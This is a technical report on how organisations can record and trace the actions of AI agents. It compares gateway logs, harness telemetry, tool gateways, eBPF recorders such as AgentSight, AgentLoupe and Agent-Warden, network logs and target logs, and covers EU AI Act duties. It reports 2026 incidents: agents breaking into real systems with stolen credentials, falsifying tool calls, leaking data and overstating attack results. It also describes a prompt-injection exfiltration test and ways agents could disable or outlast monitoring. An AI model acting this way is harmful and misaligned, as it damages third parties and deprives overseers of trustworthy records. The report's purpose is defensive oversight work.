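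- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to go further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

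This is the clearest case of evidence that was recorded but not read. The trajectories had existed for up to three months, and a targeted search took two days. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, explains why nobody had read them. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but in general it used software to review only a sample of trajectories afterwards. Sampling works badly for events this rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the sample had been a random 10% of runs. The chance that it included at least one of the six runs would have been 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Mythos 5 published its package in a single run, so the chance of sampling that run would have been 10%.

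Even a reviewer who opened the right trajectory could still have mistaken real activity for part of the simulation, because the instructions said that everything was simulated and security tests often include realistic companies. Mythos 5 made the same mistake. It considered that it might be on the real internet, where publishing the package would be an attack, but dismissed the idea. When automated scanners began to install the package, it treated them as part of the exercise. A network log would have settled the question by showing connections to real addresses outside the test environment. Anthropic says that both it and Irregular could have examined their network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic does not say which record the figure of 15 systems came from.

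Anthropic also admits to misjudging evidence in its training programme. Software flagged environments that rewarded models for cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Tests with permitted internet access, and two later disclosures by OpenAI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own security tests, counting 19 unsanctioned actions in the 122 runs it reviewed. AISI reported the incident on August 4, and Anthropic summarises it as a series of unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet. The summary does not include the date of the actions or identify the record in which AISI found them.

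The 19 actions could have come from as few as one of the 122 runs or as many as 19, since one run can contain several actions, so at most 16% of runs were affected. In Anthropic's tests, any connection to the outside was a sign that something had gone wrong, and a simple rule could have raised an alarm. AISI, however, had deliberately given the model internet access. When a test permits such connections, someone has to read what the agent did with them and compare it with what the test allowed.

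OpenAI's other cases are harder to classify. On June 18, one of its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI knew of it in August, six to eleven weeks later. Any of the three failures could have caused that delay. The list of key events in OpenAI's technical report has no entry for June 18, but that list covers the Hugging Face breach and the events that led to it.

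In September, OpenAI disclosed cases of agents posting data to public paste and file-hosting services, where anyone with the address can usually read it. A payload log would contain the data if the model wrote it into a tool-call request, but perhaps not if a script uploaded it. In the second case, the public copy is the best evidence of what leaked, while it remains online.

### An espionage campaign found in a provider's traffic

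Model traffic did reveal the misuse in one earlier case. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected an espionage campaign that September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code to do most of the work in attacking about 30 organisations, and told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

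Anthropic was in a position much closer to a gateway's here than in its own tests. The attackers controlled the harness and the machines it ran on, so Anthropic received only the model calls. Those were enough to recognise an attack, because the attackers had to send Claude their instructions and the results of its work in order to direct it.

The traffic was a less reliable record of what the attack had achieved. Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic reported only a handful of successful intrusions, and a count based on Claude's statements would have been too high. Confirming a break-in requires either a reliable result from the target's system or the victim's records.

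The attackers had the same difficulty, since they too had to check Claude's claims before they could use them.

### The cases side by side

| Case | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Record that exposed it | Was the evidence in model traffic? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face, by July 13; OpenAI, on July 20 | The victim's security data; at OpenAI, an infrastructure alert and stored files | Much of it, with some false entries | Trajectories not read; earlier alerts misjudged |
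| Anthropic's three breaches | From April 2026 | Anthropic, July 23–24 | Trajectories | Yes, though it could look like a simulation | Not read |
| AISI's tests | Not stated in Anthropic's summary | AISI, reported August 4 | A review of 122 runs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | Known to OpenAI in August | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Public paste and file-hosting services | Unclear | Disclosed by OpenAI in September | Unclear | Depends on how the agent uploaded the data | Unclear |
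| Espionage campaign | 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 | The provider's model traffic | Yes for the attempts, less so for their success | None of the three, once detected |

The two breaches with detailed reports do not show that unrecorded acts are rare, even though a lack of recording was not the main problem in them. An act that leaves no record comes to light only if somebody notices its effects, and the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The table can include only incidents that someone found, so it would look much the same however many unrecorded incidents there were.

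The delays in the table, nine days for OpenAI and about three months for Anthropic, have the same bias because they come only from incidents that were discovered. Any breach from April that is still undiscovered has already lasted longer, but it isn't in the table.

Most of these agents also ran in laboratories that kept fuller records than a company with a gateway would have. METR read the agents' complete reasoning, which a gateway in front of OpenAI's models could not have logged in readable form. OpenAI could search the machines its agents had run on, and Anthropic could review 141,006 trajectories because it had kept them. An organisation with only a metadata log could not have done either investigation.

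The cases also don't show how often ordinary agents behave this way. In the July tests, models were asked to attack software, and the usual safeguards were switched off. At least 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved correctly by any model in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and harness of its commercial products, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

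## What other records add, and what they cost

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about the July breach, and they made the connection only by comparing records. An organisation that runs its own agents can prepare for such a comparison by recording events in the harness, at a gateway for tools, in the operating system, on the network and in the systems that the agent changes, as well as at the LLM gateway. Each record covers something the others miss, and most exist only if somebody switched on the logging before the incident.

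### Harness telemetry

The harness runs the tools, so it is the obvious place to record that a tool ran. Many harnesses can send such records, or telemetry, to a central server while they work. Anthropic's Claude Code can send them as a trace, a tree of timed records called spans. Each user prompt starts a tree, with spans for the model calls and tool calls below it. A tool call has two further spans, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. If the agent hands work to a subagent, the subagent's spans appear under the tool call that started it.

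Suppose the developer in the test-repair session took four seconds to approve `run_tests.sh`, and the script then ran for nine. The gateway's log would show only a 13-second gap between model calls 3 and 4, while the trace would show the approval time and the run time separately. The trace would also connect a subagent to the main session without text matching. Researchers who have only model traffic have to guess whether the user approved an action, rejected it, or had already given permission for it. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* lists records of this for Cowork, its agent for office work.

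Claude Code's tracing is off by default. When it is on, the spans omit prompt text, tool input details and tool output unless further settings add them, and Claude Code then cuts each value at 60 KB by default. It records a tool's output only if the call returns successfully. When a call raises an error, the LLM gateway may have the better record, because the harness normally passes the error message to the model.

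Telemetry can also be lost unnoticed. Claude Code sends traces in batches, every five seconds by default, so killing the process loses the last batch. Anthropic warns that if the receiving server is unreachable, Claude Code drops the data without an error message and the agent keeps running normally. A missing span is therefore weak evidence that a tool did not run.

The harness also doesn't trace what happens inside the scripts it runs. For `run_tests.sh`, the trace can contain the command and how long it took, but not the packages the script installed or the folder it deleted. A program that the script starts can add its own spans if its developers built in tracing, but `rm` doesn't have this feature.

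### One identifier for several records

To combine two records of the same event, an investigator needs something that appears in both. The usual method is trace context, a web standard in which each request carries a `traceparent` header. The header contains one identifier for the whole trace and another for the current step. A program that receives the header can store both identifiers with its own records and pass the trace identifier to the next program.

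Claude Code adds this header to its model calls when it connects directly to Anthropic. If its address setting points to a gateway, Claude Code omits the header by default, because some proxies reject unfamiliar headers. The organisation has to set `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1` to restore it. The same setting controls whether shell commands inherit the identifier. Unless the organisation changes it, the gateway's records will lack the identifier that would link them to the others.

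Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness* shows how the two records can be used together. Claude Code sends both its model calls and its telemetry to Snowflake's gateway, which stores them in one table. An analyst can then find out which shell command took up most of a session, or why one session cost four times as much as usual. The table still contains nothing about what a command did to the computer, so Snowflake overstates its coverage by calling it "the full picture". The telemetry spans also arrive only at the end of each turn, too late to stop an action.

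Other harnesses use the same standard. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support*, for instance, explains how an application can link its spans with those of GitHub's command-line agent.

### Tool gateways

A tool gateway sits between the harness and servers that offer tools over MCP. It would have recorded nothing in the test-repair session, because the harness itself reads files, edits them and runs commands. If the agent had also opened a ticket in the company's bug tracker through one of those servers, the gateway would have recorded that call.

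If that server is remote, the harness reaches it over HTTP. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires each request to state its method and the name of the tool in its headers:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_ticket
```

The revision of 28 July 2026 introduced this rule so that gateways can sort and inspect requests without reading the body. A metadata log at a tool gateway can therefore include the tool's name, which a metadata log at an LLM gateway lacks. Any server that processes the body must reject a request whose headers don't match it, so a harness can't run a `delete_ticket` call labeled `create_ticket` on a server that follows the rules. The arguments appear only in the body unless the tool's designer marks them for copying into a header. In the specification's example of a database tool, the region is copied into a header but the query isn't.

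According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the harness starts a local server as another program on the same computer, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output, the channels through which programs read and print text. These messages have no headers and cross no network, so a tool gateway never receives them. Kovrr's *Inside the Tool Call, and Who Can See It* (2026) reports that agents in developers' editors commonly use the local method, while hosted agents typically use the remote one. Kovrr sells AI monitoring software and gives no figures for this, but if it is right, a tool gateway could cover all of a company's hosted agents and almost none of the agents on its developers' laptops.

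The July revision also makes it harder to count actions from a tool gateway's log, because two `create_ticket` calls could mean one ticket or two. As the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains, the protocol no longer has session identifiers, and each request is self-contained. A harness can include trace context, but it doesn't have to. If a server needs a confirmation from the user, it returns a question, and the harness repeats the original request with the answer attached. If the connection breaks before a result arrives, the harness has to send the request again under a new identifier, even though the first request may already have created the ticket.

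Another change may cause more model calls to bypass the LLM gateway. Until now, a tool server could use a feature called sampling to have the harness call a language model for it. The protocol's maintainers have deprecated sampling and suggest that tool servers call model providers directly. Those calls will reach the company's gateway only if the tool server's developer routes them there.

Tool gateways differ in how much they store. *Audit Every Tool Call Your Agents Make to MCP Servers* (martyn, 2026), written for the tool gateway vendor Zuplo, describes records of the tool, the signed-in caller and the outcome, including calls that the gateway refused. Without the gateway, the outside service would at best log the credential that all the company's agents share. But Zuplo never writes customers' request bodies to its logs. If an agent calls `create_refund`, the log can show who called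 it and that it succeeded, but not the amount. A payload log at the LLM gateway would contain the amount the model requested.

### How AgentSight joins model traffic and system calls

Unlike telemetry or a tool gateway, an operating-system recorder can track what a script does while it runs. AgentSpy's system-call record, for example, exposed a script that uploaded private keys. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also recorded the model traffic on the same computer, so that an investigator could trace a system call back to the model response that led to it.

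AgentSight relies on eBPF, a feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks each program for safety and runs it whenever a chosen event occurs. Nobody has to change the agent or its harness. AgentSight works in four steps:

1. It attaches probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, in libraries such as OpenSSL. The probes copy each prompt before encryption and each response after decryption.
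2. Other probes record when a program starts, opens a file or connects to a host. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and the processes descended from it.
3. A separate program joins the two streams, using three clues: process ancestry, a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response, and text such as a file name or command that appears both in the response and in a system call.
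4. A second language model reads the joined record, looks for signs of an attack or a fault, and gives an explanation and a confidence score.

The clues often disagree. The table applies them to the response that requested `run_tests.sh`, with invented times.

| Event on the laptop | Descends from the harness? | Within 500 ms? | Text in the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness starts `run_tests.sh` after 40 ms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
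| The script deletes `build/` after 6 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| The script connects to `metrics.example.net` after 15 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| The developer opens `run_tests.sh` in her editor after 200 ms | No | Yes | Yes |

Ancestry is the most useful of the three clues here because it connects the deletion and the upload to the script and excludes the editor, which the other two clues would include. It helps less if two subagents run `npm test` at the same moment inside one harness. Both commands then have the same ancestor, time and text, and AgentSight could attach either one to the wrong response. Zheng and colleagues say the three clues together establish causes "definitively", but they give no error rate for the matching.

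In AgentSight's main test, researchers asked an agent to download and build a C program. The project's README sent the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed it, reading `/etc/passwd`, which lists a computer's user accounts, and sending the file to a collection server with a command that looked like part of the build. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the session as an attack with high confidence.

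This shows that the method can produce a record short enough to read. It is weaker evidence that system calls were necessary, because the agent's own command read and sent the file. A payload log would probably have contained the hidden instruction, the command and its reported output. The system calls also confirm that the file was opened and the connection made, but a script that concealed the theft would have been a harder test.

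Another of their cases does depend on the operating system. When six agents worked on the same code, some had to wait because others had locked the files. A gateway's log would have shown only that some tool calls took a long time.

AgentSight caused little slowdown. Zheng and colleagues timed three tasks on one server, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. It added 3.4% to the time taken to explore a code repository, 4.9% to writing code and 0.4% to compiling. They advertise an overhead of under 3%, which is true of the average but not of the first two tasks. The 4.9% is 1.1 seconds on a 22.5-second task, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much between runs, so three runs can't establish the figure precisely.

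### Delayed actions: AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden

AgentSight's clues fail when an agent's work continues without the agent. For example, if an agent adds an hourly job to cron, the Linux program that runs scheduled tasks, cron starts the job, so the job's process does not descend from the harness. The job can also start up to an hour later, far outside the half-second window.

The workshop paper *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by labelling the things an agent touches. When the harness sends a new prompt, AgentLoupe gives that interaction a number and stores the number in the kernel. Any program the harness then starts inherits the number, and so does any file that program writes. A program that later opens or runs the file also takes on the number, no matter who started that program. Sockets, the endpoints through which programs exchange data, carry the number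 in the same way.

In the first test, an agent wrote a script and a cron entry to run it every hour. The script opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the computer. When cron later ran the script, the new process picked up the number from the file, and AgentLoupe linked the connection to the model call that had produced the script. In the second test, one session planted an instruction in `AGENTS.md`, a file that agents read for standing guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

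The same idea should help detect the backdoor that AgentSpy missed, in which a script added an attacker's address to a project's Git settings. A later `git push` has to open the settings file, which would be labelled. Nobody has reported testing this case.

Labels can spread too far. If every program that reads a labelled file passes the label on, a nightly backup could mark half the disk. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new number for each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one, instead of merging the two. Bao and colleagues say they have not measured how often the labels are wrong or missing. They also argue from AgentSight's design that it would fail in both tests, but they don't report running it on either attack.

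In speed tests with five runs of each task, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time for exploring a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling, an average of just under 7%. AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on the same machine. With label-spreading switched off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compiling 0.1% faster, so differences that small are not meaningful.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, also follow files to unrelated processes but don't read prompts at all. Agent-Warden marks the agent's process and then applies four rules:

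- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- A marked process marks any regular file it writes to.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

In the test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program read the file after the agent had finished. Agent-Warden reconstructed this chain of events in all 120 runs, across two kinds of processor and two ways of storing the marks. All the runs used the same prepared scenario, so they show that the results are repeatable but don't show whether the software works with real agents.

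The fourth rule catches programs that finish their work and exit within milliseconds, but it can mark too much. If cron starts a job that reads a marked file, the job's exit would mark cron. The first rule would then mark every job that cron started afterwards. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule produces false links and that a parent may have made no use of what its child did.

| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
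|---|---|---|---|
| Reads model traffic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Follows a file to an unrelated process | Not in its design | Yes | Yes |
| Records network activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Added running time | 0.4% to 4.9% | 4.5% to 8.0% | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| Runs behind the timing | 3 per task | 5 per task | 90 rounds |
| Error rate on varied tasks | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The running times in the table come from different tasks and machines. Agent-Warden's workload was an artificial cycle that started programs and handled files, without waiting for a model.

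Agent-Warden's marks also disappear when the computer restarts, and can disappear earlier if the kernel needs the memory. If an attacker set a job to run at the next restart, there would be no chain of marks to follow.

### What was asked for

A record of system calls has the opposite weakness to a gateway's log. It can show that an agent deleted `old_invoices/`, but the calls are the same whether the developer asked for the deletion, the model misread her request, or a web page injected the instruction. Bao and colleagues point out that whether a change to cron's schedule is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. Agent-Warden alone would show that something associated with an agent changed the schedule, but a person would still have to find out why.

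System-call records also usually don't include file contents. If an agent corrects one invoice and damages another in the same file, the record may show only that it wrote to `invoices.csv`. To find the damage, someone has to compare the file with an earlier version.

Kovrr claims that monitoring software on a computer detects only a familiar program "behaving the way it always behaves". That is a fair description of software that only checks whether a program is on an approved list. A recorder that captures each system call can detect more, as AgentSpy's private-key case showed.

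### The network and the target's own logs

A network log requires no support from the harness. For `run_tests.sh`, it could show connections to a package registry and to `metrics.example.net`, and how much data was sent. It covers subagents, background jobs and programs that the agent wrote itself, as long as their traffic passes through the point where the log is recorded.

A network log is weakest when the destination is permitted. A company that uses GitHub has to allow connections to it, and without decryption, a push of source code to the company's repository looks much like a push to a stranger's. When the harness calls a remote MCP server, it opens a separate connection, so the network log can at least contain the server's name. Kovrr places remote tool calls inside the encrypted connection to the model provider, but that is true only when the provider calls the tool.

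The best evidence of an effect usually comes from the system where it took place. A bank's records show whether it moved the money, and a database can log that a row changed. This evidence doesn't depend on what the harness reports about its own actions, and it reveals changes that no other record would lead you to expect. It also settles cases where an agent claims to have issued a refund but the database contains none.

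However, a target's log normally lacks the reason for the change. It often lacks the person behind it too, because agents may share a credential. The organisation can improve on this by sending an identifier that the target will store. For example, an agent's tool could put the trace identifier in a payment's reference field. If a supplier complained about that payment, the organisation could search its gateway's log for the identifier and find the prompt that led to the payment.

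Many targets also belong to another company, so the agent's owner may have to ask for the log. That company may refuse, or may keep the log for only a few weeks. A target can also record only what reaches it. If a refund never reached the bank, the bank's log can't show where it got stuck.

### Who controls the recorder

A record is most useful when neither the agent nor the person who started it could have altered it. Harness telemetry does poorly by this standard. Administrators can lock the destination of Claude Code's telemetry, but a developer can still switch off one kind of record unless administrators lock that setting too. A setting in a code repository can also turn telemetry off if nobody has fixed the value elsewhere. An agent that can edit those settings could in principle do the same. In the July breach, the danger was more direct because some of OpenAI's agents falsified tool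 calls while the harness was recording them.

An operating-system recorder is harder to interfere with, because installing or removing it takes administrator rights. The kernel boundary is "tamper-proof", as Zheng and colleagues call it, only while the agent lacks those rights. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume a trustworthy kernel and an attacker who doesn't control it. Agents in the July breach took administrator-level control of a server, so a company can't rely on that assumption alone. It can limit the damage by copying records every few seconds to a machine the agent can't reach.

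AgentSight and AgentLoupe also depend on finding the right encryption functions. A harness that ships with a different encryption library needs a probe for that library. Until someone adds one, the recorder still logs the connections but can't read the prompts.

A customer usually can't install a system recorder for an agent that runs on a vendor's servers, or for code that a model provider runs in its own containers, because the kernel belongs to the vendor. The customer then depends on what the vendor exports. For example, Claude Code's cloud sessions can send telemetry, but settings on employees' laptops don't apply to them, and the session's network rules must allow the telemetry to reach the company's collector. Some of these sessions start from a shared chat channel, where Claude works under one identity for the whole organisation. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields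 in that telemetry to find out who gave the instruction. The target's log may be the only independent evidence, so it's worth checking what it contains before giving a hosted agent access.

### Privacy and storage

Every record that helps explain an agent's actions also reveals something about the people around the agent. The probes in AgentSight and AgentLoupe read traffic before encryption, so they can capture passwords and sign-in tokens as well as prompts. If someone attached them to a browser, they could also capture an employee's private messages. Agent-Warden avoids this by not reading traffic, but even a file name such as `redundancies_draft.xlsx` can reveal confidential information.

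A company that doesn't want to store whole messages can sometimes log only the field it needs. For example, the designer of a refund tool could mark the amount, in cents, for copying into an MCP header. A tool gateway could then log the amount without storing the customer's name or the rest of the request.

Cloudflare could easily afford to store a full payload log of its gateway traffic. The gateway handles about 241 billion tokens a month, which at roughly four bytes per token is just under one terabyte before compression. Most of the log would be history that had already been sent. If the total were 23 times the new text, as in the University of Washington's collection, storing each passage once would take only about 42 gigabytes a month. Screenshots from browser agents would add much more.

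System-call records grow with the work the computer does, so compiling a large program could produce far more entries than running a short script. In the cron test, AgentLoupe wrote 165 entries for five model interactions, an average of 33 each. At that rate, Cloudflare's 20 million monthly requests would produce more than 650 million entries. Merging events reduces the volume, and AgentSight cut 521 events to 37 this way, but the software may merge away an event that an investigator needs.

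### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act will require logging for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and for AI used for safety in certain regulated products. The requirement would not normally apply to an agent that repairs an invoice program.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and help them monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the company that supplies the system to keep these logs, and Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each is responsible only for the logs under its control, and must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months,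 unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act doesn't mention LLM gateways, so whether a gateway's log would be enough is a matter of interpretation. Suppose a system summarises job applications for a recruiter, who makes every decision. A payload log might contain most of the relevant events, if all the calls went through the gateway and the company kept the text for six months. A metadata log would be very hard to defend, because nobody could tell from token counts that the system treated women's applications differently.

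If an agent rejects applicants itself, even a payload log would probably not be enough on its own. The log would contain the model's request to reject someone, but not whether the database changed. The harness might also discard every application without a degree certificate before it called the model. Those applicants would not appear in the gateway's log, and the risk that Article 12 is concerned with would lie in discarding them. The supplier would also need at least the harness's events and the applicant database's log.

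The Act has more specific logging rules for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by face. The logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. A gateway that relays calls to a language model would normally hold little of this.

### Which record answers which question

In the table, "reported" means the record contains another program's account of the event. The columns describe an LLM gateway with a payload log, harness telemetry that includes content, and an operating-system recorder that logs system calls but doesn't read model traffic.

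| Question | LLM gateway | Harness telemetry | Tool gateway | Operating system | Network | Target's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| What did the model request? | Yes | Yes | Remote MCP tools only | No | No | No |
| Did a person approve it? | Only if reported | Yes | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Did the tool run? | Reported | Yes, by the harness's account | Reported, for remote tools | Often, for local tools | No | If the request arrived |
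| What did a script do on the computer? | Only what it printed | Only what it printed | No | Mostly | Connections only | No |
| Which hosts did the computer contact? | No | No | Remote tool servers only | Yes | Yes | Only its own visitors |
| Did a remote record change? | Reported | Reported | Reported | No | No | Yes |
| What happened after the session ended? | No | No | Later remote tool calls | Yes, while recording | Later connections | Later changes to the target |
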